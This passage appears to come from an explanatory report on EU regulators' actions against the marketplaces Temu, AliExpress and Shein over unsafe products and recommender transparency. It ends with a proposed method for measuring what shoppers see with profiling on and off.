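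The duty to reduce risks can address problems that disclosure doesn't, such as recommendations for dangerous goods. In July 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that the marketplace Temu had broken the law by not properly assessing the risk of illegal products. The Commission's test purchases suggested that shoppers were very likely to come across unsafe goods, including baby toys and small electronics. Temu's assessment had relied on general industry information instead of details about its marketplace. The equivalent mistake with a recommendation agent would be to test it against a standard list of banned words without checking what it suggests alongside a given chemical.

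AliExpress, an Alibaba marketplace, avoided a dispute over its recommender by promising changes, which the European Commission made legally binding in June 2025. The commitments cover the transparency of its recommendations and advertising, and how it identifies traders and handles reports of illegal goods. At the same time, the Commission preliminarily found that AliExpress had not done enough to limit illegal products.

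In February 2026 the Commission opened proceedings against the online retailer Shein. It is investigating whether Shein explains its recommendations properly and offers an accessible option that doesn't use profiling. The investigation also covers illegal products and design features that may be addictive, such as points and rewards for using the app. Opening proceedings doesn't mean the Commission has found a breach.

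To judge whether these duties work, the Commission would need to measure what shoppers see. It could create new accounts, search for the same hundred products with profiling on and off, and record the prices, sellers and number of unsafe items in the first 20 results. If unsafe items fell from 4% of results to 1% after a platform changed its recommender, shoppers would be safer regardless of what its terms and conditions explained. If the prices and products were the same with profiling on and off, turning it off would have given shoppers more privacy but no better selection.
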